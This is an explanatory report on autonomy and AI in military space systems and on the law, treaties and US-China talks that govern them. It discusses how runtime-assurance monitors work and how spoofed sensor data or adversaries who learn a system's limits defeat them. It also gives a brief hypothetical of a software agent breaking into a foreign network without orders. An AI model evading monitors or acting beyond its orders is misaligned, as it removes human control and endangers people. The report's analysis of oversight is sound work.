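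A limit on the number of shots is harder to enforce across a network of satellites. If each of 2,000 satellites may fire once, the network may fire 2,000 times. A shared limit of four shots would require the satellites to signal each other whenever they fire, over links that an enemy may be jamming. Commanders could instead authorize only four satellites to fire once each, but those four might be out of range when a missile is launched. This is a practical problem for Golden Dome. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that its space-based interceptor has "an autonomous element", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

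### A simple program that overrules a learned one

In runtime assurance, a learned controller flies the vehicle while a simple monitor predicts whether the vehicle will break a safety limit. If so, a switch transfers control to a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by switching to a preset roll and pull-up.

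Suppose a learned controller is steering an inspection satellite towards a broken one, and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its closing speed and a is its deceleration. At 2 metres a second, that is 4 ÷ 0.02, or 200 metres. If the backup needs ten seconds to take over, the satellite covers another 20 metres, so the monitor must switch to the backup at 220 metres. (This ignores orbital motion, which has little effect over a few minutes.) An engineer can check that rule by hand, but nobody can check the thousands of numbers inside a neural network that way. The backup only has to stop the satellite safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as fundamental to the design that the backup need not match the learned controller's skill.

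The monitor is cautious, so it will sometimes interrupt a controller that would have stopped in time. A gentler version, called a filter, changes the controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. But a filter works best with direct access to the thrusters. Safeguards that can only change the waypoints sent to a satellite tend to step in more often than necessary, according to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026).

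The monitor also needs accurate measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper about radio networks, examines whether a monitor can still evaluate its switching rule when an attacker has corrupted its data. In the example, a sensor that overstated the distance by 100 metres would make the monitor switch with only 120 metres left, and the satellites would collide.

Most runtime assurance monitors check whether a vehicle is safe, not whether a command serves the mission, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They can keep an armed satellite from crashing into its target, but they can't establish that the target is the right one, because nobody has a formula for hostile intent like the v²/(2a) formula for stopping distance.

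An early warning from a watchdog doesn't always mean that a backup should take over. Hobbs and colleagues tried a watchdog on data from a neural network's flight on a CubeSat, apparently the Air Force Research Laboratory test described earlier. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds it could no longer do both, so it turned the sensor away from the assigned direction. The watchdog's forecast had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier, which would give a backup plenty of time. But the network was right to avoid the Sun, so an automatic switch might have replaced a controller that was working properly.

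### What to do when contact ends

A satellite that detects a problem usually enters safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground. This protects it from most faults but interrupts its work. If jamming alone could trigger safe mode, an enemy could stop the satellite's work without physically damaging it. A jammed communications satellite may therefore do better to keep following its last instructions for some hours.

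Permission to use force should expire soon after a weapon loses contact with its operators. A delay of five minutes would cover brief interruptions, but nobody could recall the weapon during that time. This rule conflicts with the purpose of orbiting interceptors, because an enemy could jam them, wait five minutes and then launch its missiles.

### One satellite with nobody to ask

Suppose an imaging satellite 500 kilometres up, carrying a jammer for its own defence, has lost contact. Its camera and a small radar detect an object 40 kilometres away, closing at 2 metres a second, which would reach the satellite in about five and a half hours. Under these illustrative limits, the satellite starts with the steps that are easiest to undo.

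| Condition | What the satellite may do alone | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects an object | Record it and try other antennas, relays and ground stations | Almost none |
| Object within 30 km, by either sensor | Change frequency and close the camera's shutter | Some lost pictures |
| Object within 20 km and due to pass within 5 km, by both sensors | Move away once and return, changing speed by 2 metres a second in total | Fuel and an interrupted service |

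The satellite must never approach the object, jam it or loosen its own limits. Its owner may lose the satellite because of these restrictions, but jamming another country's satellite by mistake could do more harm than losing one camera satellite.

The satellite has to move early. If it changes its speed by 0.5 metres a second along its path, then after one orbit of 5,680 seconds it is about 8,500 metres (3 × 0.5 × 5,680) from where it would have been. A second push stops the drift and two more bring the satellite back, so the four pushes use up the 2 metres a second. The object comes about 11 kilometres closer during that first orbit, so waiting until it was five kilometres away would be too late. Moving early also provides evidence about the object, because a drifting wreck won't follow the satellite. An object that does follow is much more suspicious, but the operators still decide whether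 to use the jammer.

When the sensors disagree, the right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases and misses 5 percent of real approaches, and their errors are unrelated. A satellite that acts on either sensor reacts wrongly in about 2 percent of harmless cases but misses only 0.25 percent of real approaches. One that waits for both reacts wrongly in only 0.01 percent of harmless cases but misses nearly 10 percent of real approaches. The satellite should therefore close a shutter if either sensor detects an approach, but use fuel to move only if both do. This rule has a weakness if an enemy dazzles the camera, because the satellite will stay where it is and keep looking.

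### Why tests miss things

Engineers have to show that these limits work, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" that makes this difficult. Operators won't allow many tests of a system they don't trust, which limits the testing that could earn their trust. Before the CubeSat flight, the engineers ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with a copy of the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests showed that the satellite needed more time to settle between commands. Even eight perfect hardware tests could not have ruled out a 31 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence.

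More simulations help only with conditions that the simulator represents. The simulated flights later matched the real one, usually to within five degrees, but the engineers had given the simulations the real flight's starting conditions. The engineers had not yet tested how the controller handled broken sensors or actuators.

Test averages are even less useful when there is an opponent. If software fails in one situation out of 10,000, that situation will seldom arise by chance. But an enemy who tries 1,000 different harmless approaches has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and an enemy who finds it can use it every time.

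An update can also introduce new errors, even when it makes a model more accurate overall. Suppose an old model mislabels 30 of 1,000 test images and its replacement mislabels only 20. All 20 may be images that the old model labeled correctly, so an approval based on the old model's tests gives little indication of where the new one fails.

### The Pentagon's rules and its testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to withhold some data from the developers, including unfamiliar examples, and to test against deliberate deception. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must also support ways to return the software to an earlier version or a safer mode if it malfunctions.

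The manual covers missile defence, but it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The CubeSat's network was trained with reinforcement learning, and Maven's language models are a form of generative AI. General testing rules still apply to both kinds of AI. No later edition of the manual is publicly known. GAO reports that the Pentagon planned to revise its wider testing policy by the end of 2026, but the recommendation that prompted this was about involving testers earlier and did not concern AI.

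The Pentagon also has fewer people to apply the rules. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, went from 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025 to 30 in June, after an order from the defence secretary, and back up to 45 by January 2026. Positions for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 to three and then rose to nine. The office cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but still had nearly four for each position, up from three. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee programmes outside their expertise, which made weapons more likely to reach units with undocumented flaws.

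Fast-track programmes get even less attention. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work.

The officials preparing the new command for autonomous weapons want "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to determine which systems they buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a demanding test, but it comes after the weapon is in use, and no ordinary war will test an interceptor meant for a nuclear attack. A Senate draft of the defence bill would give a similar command its own authority for operational testing (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).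 This is not unusual, because the armed services already have their own test agencies, but it would matter more if DOT&E were too small to check the results.

An independent evaluation would need access to the model, its training data, and test cases that the developer has never seen. It would also need specialists whose job is to break the system and whose careers don't depend on the delivery date. They should test the crew and the software together, because good technical scores may not predict how a system performs in operations, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out. They would have to repeat the tests after each significant update. The manual already provides for much of the access, so the main shortage is probably of specialists.

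### Who gets the bandwidth

Suppose jamming leaves a relay satellite with 50 megabits a second, and air-defence batteries near two towns each need 30. A learned model scores the first battery slightly higher and cuts off the second, whose crew now have only their own radar and learn of an incoming missile a minute later. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply because the software hasn't fired anything, but the software has still determined which town is better defended. A program that points a tracking sensor at one region instead of another can have the same effect.

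*Decisions without deciders*, the Space Review article on such rules, proposes that the Pentagon require decision records in its contracts and make suppliers demonstrate them before delivery. A record for the two batteries might look like this.

| Item | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state and confidence | Capacity 50 megabits a second; jamming, 90 percent | Whether the software had bad information |
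| Options with scores | First battery 0.61; second battery 0.58 | How close the choice was |
| Model version | 4.2 | Which software to test again |
| Claimed authority | Priority order 17, valid until midnight | Whether anyone had permitted the choice |

The software has to save these items when it acts. The article warns against asking a second model for an explanation afterwards, because that explanation may be plausible but untrue. A Pentagon rule from September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and main datasets they use to write or test code (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). These records would help trace a faulty version, but they don't cover individual decisions in the field.

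A record lets investigators assign responsibility, compensate a user who lost service and correct the model, but it can't restore the second battery's link while the missile is in the air. The article's other two proposals come closer to controlling the system's actions. One is to agree on priorities for satellite services in peacetime, with conditions for overriding them. The other is to give a named official the power to override an allocation in an emergency. The claimed authority could also become a control if the software had to find a valid order before acting. This check would take milliseconds, but an overly broad order would permit almost any action.

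### Enemies who learn the limits

An enemy that learns the limits can plan around them. It could hold its satellite just over 20 kilometres from the one in the example, or approach a second time once that satellite has used the one move it is allowed. If the limits allowed unlimited moves, the enemy could keep approaching until the satellite ran out of fuel. At 2 metres a second for each round trip, a satellite with enough fuel for 100 metres a second of manoeuvres could respond to 50 approaches.

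Removing the limits would arguably give an enemy more to exploit. A satellite that may jam or shoot on its own judgment can be provoked into attacking an innocent one, which is much worse than being tricked into wasting fuel on a move. Owners can also announce what their satellites will never do alone and keep the exact trigger distances secret. If a satellite chose the distance at which it moves away at random between 15 and 25 kilometres, an object that stopped at 20 would trigger the move only half the time, and the enemy would learn less from each attempt. Testers could still check both ends of the range.

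This reply is convincing for a satellite that protects itself by moving or closing a shutter, because tricking it does the owner little harm. It is much weaker for orbiting interceptors. An enemy who suspects a limit of four shots will fire a fifth missile. A limit of 100 would let the interceptors stop a larger attack, but it would also allow 100 mistaken shots.

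## Law, policy and international agreements

Commanders can loosen the limits in their own software at any time. Laws and international agreements are harder to change, but most of them long predate the use of AI in weapons. How much they restrain military AI depends on whom they bind, what they forbid, what they leave out and whether anyone can tell when a state breaks them.

### The law of armed conflict

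International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whether a person or a program picked the target. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

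Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest version of these rules. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the core rules still bind them as customary law, which develops when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. A ship's crew with 22 seconds before a missile arrives can verify very little, so the law requires little of them. Staff who put a building on a target list weeks before a war can get a new photograph of it. If they run short of time only because a commander wants a thousand targets in a day, it is much harder to argue that checking was not feasible. Complying with the duty to cancel an attack can also depend on the weapon's design. If an operator learns after launch that the target is a civilian rocket, they can cancel the attack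 only if the designers included a way to make the interceptor miss.

Proportionality is difficult to put into software, especially for attacks in orbit. A commercial satellite that supplies images to an army may be a lawful target, but one satellite can serve soldiers, ambulances and banks at once. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm an attacker has to count, such as lost navigation signals or debris that hits another satellite years later. A program might estimate how many receivers would lose their signal, but it could not work out whether that harm was excessive unless someone had already decided how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. That person would probably have to set the limit without knowing which attack it would apply to.

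The law neither requires a person to approve each attack nor bans weapons for being autonomous. Its duties fall on states and people. A conviction for a war crime usually requires intent or at least recklessness, so if no one foresaw a software error, there may be nobody to convict, although the state can still owe compensation.

Outsiders can usually check compliance only after an attack, and they depend on the attacker for records. The Pentagon, for example, has not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike. Parties to the 1977 protocol must review whether a new weapon would break the law, but they don't have to publish the results. They also have no agreed method for reviewing software that changes with each update.

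### Why most weapons in orbit are legal

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds more than 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China. Article IV forbids them to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or station them elsewhere in space. It also forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in orbit around the Earth. A satellite that carries a jammer, a projectile or a missile interceptor therefore doesn't break Article IV. The UN Charter still applies in space, so a state may use such a weapon only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission.

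The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately avoided a general ban on military activity in orbit, since both already used satellites for military work. In 1972 they agreed to a narrower ban in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which forbade them to develop, test or deploy space-based defences against long-range missiles. That treaty would have prohibited the orbiting interceptors of Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

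Since 2008, China and Russia have proposed a treaty against weapons in space. American officials object that the draft has no means of verification and would allow ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which both countries have tested. Space weapons are also hard to define, because a satellite that can grab a broken craft to repair it can grab a working one too. Samson and West expect progress on American interceptors to revive efforts to outlaw them. They think this could distract from a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests and damage American influence in a four-year UN process on preventing an arms race in space.

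Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to have due regard for each other's interests. If a state has reason to believe that something it plans could cause harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities, it must consult them first. The article doesn't define how close one satellite may come to another, set a deadline for consultation or oblige states to reach agreement. A satellite that moves within minutes under advance authorization leaves no time for consultation, so its owner would have to consult other states when writing the rule that authorizes the move.

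Outside observers can seldom tell what is inside a satellite, even when they can see it approaching another one. The Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's stations on the Moon but gives them no right to inspect a satellite before or after launch. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have urged states to respect the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen of the 15 members voted for it, and China abstained. The United States had alleged that Russia was building such a weapon, but adopting the resolution would not have shown whether it was.

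### Human control of nuclear weapons

The five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have all promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, though the promises cover different steps, according to the Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

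| Statement | What people are to control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, Section 1638 | The "execution" of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in law |
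| US report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" | Political pledge |
| Russian report, 2026 | Human judgment plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by top leaders | Political pledge |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons | Political pledge |

"Informing" is the most important word in the table because it means the 2022 paper covers the warning and advice that come before a decision. Suppose software assesses a satellite alarm, ranks the possible responses and shows a president one recommendation, and the president accepts it with a minute left. That would satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, because a person made the decision. It would probably satisfy Section 1638 too, if officers then carried out the order themselves. Under the 2022 paper, people would also have to be involved in the warning and the advice,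 but the paper doesn't say how much involvement is enough. An officer who glanced at the software's assessment and passed it on might count.

Section 1638 has the firmest legal status because only Congress can repeal it, whereas a president can drop a pledge at any time. But its wording is weak and gives a court little to enforce: the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that people carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

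None of these statements gives other countries a way to verify compliance. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

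Such talks may soon have a venue. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first meeting of all three countries' leaders on 19 November 2026 and promised to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. The summary, from a Russian state outlet, mentions no commitment on AI in nuclear command. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), analysts quoted before the meeting expected no major agreement.

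Pledges to keep nuclear weapons under human control are more believable than most promises that cannot be verified, because leaders rarely want to give up their own control. This reason is weaker for a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders first. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system for that case, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that every nuclear power would maintain human control.

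### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a result. After eight years of talks, the 2021 review conference ended without binding controls, as Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

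By the next review conference, in November 2026, a UN group of government experts had drafted "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted states to turn these into a binding protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). An Irish-led group of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

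Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The talks have so far produced no new prohibition. Russia was the main obstacle. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that delegates then argued over a few words until after four in the morning. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, though diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegation, unlike the Russian one, had tried to find wording that everyone could accept.

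Sources differ on the European position. France and Germany were among the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. But according to the Guardian's account of the conference, summarized in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, both preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations but not a binding result. The same account lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

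Opponents of a treaty argue that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that each state should apply it through its own controls. Russia also rejects phrases such as "meaningful human control" because international law doesn't define them. This objection has some force, since a treaty that left the phrase undefined would let each party decide what it meant. But negotiators can define their terms, and the existing law is vague too. For example, it is unclear whether an officer who has 3.6 seconds to approve each target is breaking the duty to take feasible precautions. A treaty could settle that by setting a minimum review time.

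Another objection is that law-abiding states would bind themselves while others cheated. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" when speaking about a non-binding declaration on military AI. The United States and China both declined to sign the declaration in 2026. A treaty will be even harder to agree if governments hesitate over a promise with no legal force.

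A treaty might also do little about weapons in space. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. An interceptor that attacks missiles doesn't target people, so the ban would cover it only if it counted as unpredictable. Its owner would say it was predictable and keep the test results secret.

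Decision-support systems such as Maven may also fall outside the proposed rules. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, while Maven leaves the formal decision to a person. An earlier UN draft required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack, which could have covered software like Maven. American and Russian delegates removed that requirement in September, according to RBC-Ukraine, a news agency.

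Campaigners could also seek a treaty outside the CCW, where no opponent could block it. Governments banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, and Bonnie Docherty, an adviser at Human Rights Watch, pointed out that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage companies and smaller armies from using them, but it would not bind the states building the most advanced military space systems. A weaker agreement could do more for safety in orbit if those states joined it and kept to it.

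### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon moved towards fewer restrictions on AI in 2026. In January, Hegseth issued a memo setting out a new strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes. The memo ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services within 180 days, to stop suppliers from setting limits stricter than the law. It binds Pentagon staff, who can exempt themselves from it or replace it, and other countries cannot enforce it.

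Two years earlier, at a summit in South Korea, the United States had endorsed a non-binding blueprint on military AI that called for human control of nuclear decisions. In 2025, an expert commission that advised the same series of summits recommended that no AI program ever be able to authorize a nuclear strike. It also recommended that governments assign human responsibility for a system from its design through its use. The American position on nuclear weapons has stayed close to this. On conventional weapons, Washington now relies on existing law and Directive 3000.09, which it is revising.

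Congress could set firmer limits on military AI. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment, accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). A law like this would bind the Pentagon but not other countries' militaries, and Congress would have to demand records to see whether officers complied.

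The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether a supplier can limit by contract how the armed forces use its product. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for many military purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. It argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that commanders can't rely on software if its maker might object in the middle of an operation. It also said it had no interest in either use Anthropic had ruled out.

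Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from data the government may legally buy. It offered to work with the Pentagon on making these weapons more reliable, but would not drop its limits on either use.

The Pentagon's argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations or withdraw its software during a war. It is weaker against limits both sides can read before they sign, because a buyer who dislikes them can choose another supplier. If the Pentagon did not want the two uses, the limits would have barely restricted it at first. But they would still have applied if it later changed its policy, which is probably why each side cared so much about them.

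When the talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon ended the contract and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company sued, arguing that Congress had meant such powers for suppliers who might sabotage American systems, and that the government was punishing the company for its views. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the label was lawful.

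Even if Anthropic wins, its contract terms would be a narrow safeguard. They would bind only customers who use Claude, and the Pentagon can buy models from other companies. They also did not stop analysts from using Claude in Maven to help find and compare targets, since people still approved the attacks. A supplier can see little of what its model does on a classified network, so it might never learn that someone had broken the terms.

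### The agreements between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met that month, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks about AI. Axios and Reuters reported the agreement. American officials call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's new name for AI, while China's statement called them an AI dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced their launch around 11 November, according to a headline linked from Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

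A channel for incidents lets one government tell another about an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, though it does not prohibit anything. For example, if an American software agent broke into a Chinese satellite company's network without orders, American officials could tell China and help to shut the agent down. China would have to decide whether to believe them, but they would be more believable if they used the channel to report the intrusion within an hour and shared their records than if they stayed silent until China discovered it.

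If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi went further when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the same claim. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Frudd reports that the White House did not answer questions about the agreement. No joint text is publicly known.

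The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi's proposal was about AI in general, whereas Bessent described a finished agreement about war.

Bessent's wording also leaves a lot open. A person is "involved" in an attack if they approve each shot, but arguably also if they supervise an automatic system or signed its rules a month earlier. What makes a military action "major" is also unclear. Firing a Golden Dome interceptor at a single missile over another country's territory might count, and so might jamming one warning satellite, which could be much more dangerous than its small scale suggests. Later in the same interview, Bessent used a narrower phrase, saying that no major operation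 should be "launched" without a person. An army could keep that promise if a general started a campaign and software chose every target after that.

### When the limit is in software

Arms control has worked best when inspectors could measure something. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so they produced different neutron patterns, which the Soviet Union could not have faked by changing software.

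A software limit has no such signature. An inspector who read a satellite's code before launch could confirm that its jammer needed a person's approval, but the owner could later remove that requirement with a software update. A one-megabyte update takes eight seconds to send over a link of one megabit per second.

Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint, a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters it. Matching fingerprints would show that the code loaded on the ground is the code an inspector approved. A tamper-proof chip on board would have to keep reporting the fingerprint to show that the satellite was still running that code a year later. The owner might fear that a rival's chip was a spying device, and the rival might suspect that the owner's chip was reporting a false number.

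Even a matching fingerprint would not show how a neural network will behave. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn a network's internal numbers into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Watching the satellite would not help much either, because if its software acts alone only when the radio link is down, observers could watch a thousand ordinary approaches without seeing it do so.

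Negotiations also move more slowly than the technology. The Geneva experts have two years, and an armed force could replace its models several times in that period. This is a good reason to write rules about what weapons do, such as attacking without approval, rather than about particular kinds of AI.

Governments can avoid some of these problems by choosing measures that depend less on reading code. The examples in the table are illustrative.

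| Measure | Example | What the other side can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule | No unannounced approach within 50 km of a warning satellite | The distance, by radar and telescope | The satellite's purpose and software |
| Notification | A day's notice before a missile test or close approach | Whether the event matches the notice | Events the owner chooses not to announce |
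| Hotline | A call about an odd manoeuvre | Whether someone answers, and how quickly | Whether the answer is true |
| Inspection | Looking for a projectile before launch | Physical equipment, and a copy of the code | Later software updates |

Behavioural rules are the most promising for satellites, as long as the distance limits are wide. Estimates of how close Kosmos-2612 came to the ICEYE satellite differed so much that observers would have argued about whether it had broken a one-kilometre limit, but every estimate put it well inside a 50-kilometre one. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and 155 states then voted for a UN resolution supporting such a ban, with Russia and China voting against. Other countries can check this promise easily because a broken satellite leaves debris that their radars can track.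 However, the promise doesn't cover jammers or weapons in orbit, or restrict whether software may fire them.

Notifications would help software as well as people, since a program given advance notice of a manoeuvre would be less likely to classify it as an attack. But the notice has to reach the people or systems monitoring the manoeuvre. In 1995, a Norwegian rocket built to study the northern lights alarmed Russia. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. An automated system would need an up-to-date list of such notices and a rule for treating them with some suspicion, since an attacker could falsely announce a harmless inspection.

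A hotline suits events that take hours, such as the slow approach of an inspection satellite. A call can't prevent an automatic jammer from responding in less than a second, but it may stop leaders from escalating in response. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

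Inspection gives the strongest evidence but requires the most trust. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The treaty expired in February 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation.

Inspectors could achieve more by checking hardware than by checking software. A software update can't add a projectile to a satellite, and a satellite with only enough fuel to change its speed by 20 metres a second can't chase many others. Inspectors could check for projectiles and confirm the fuel limit before launch, perhaps without reading any code, although the owner would have to let them near secret equipment. The owner would also give up these capabilities for the satellite's whole life, which a government that fears a war in orbit may refuse to do. Jammers are harder to limit this way, because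 an ordinary communications satellite already carries a powerful transmitter.
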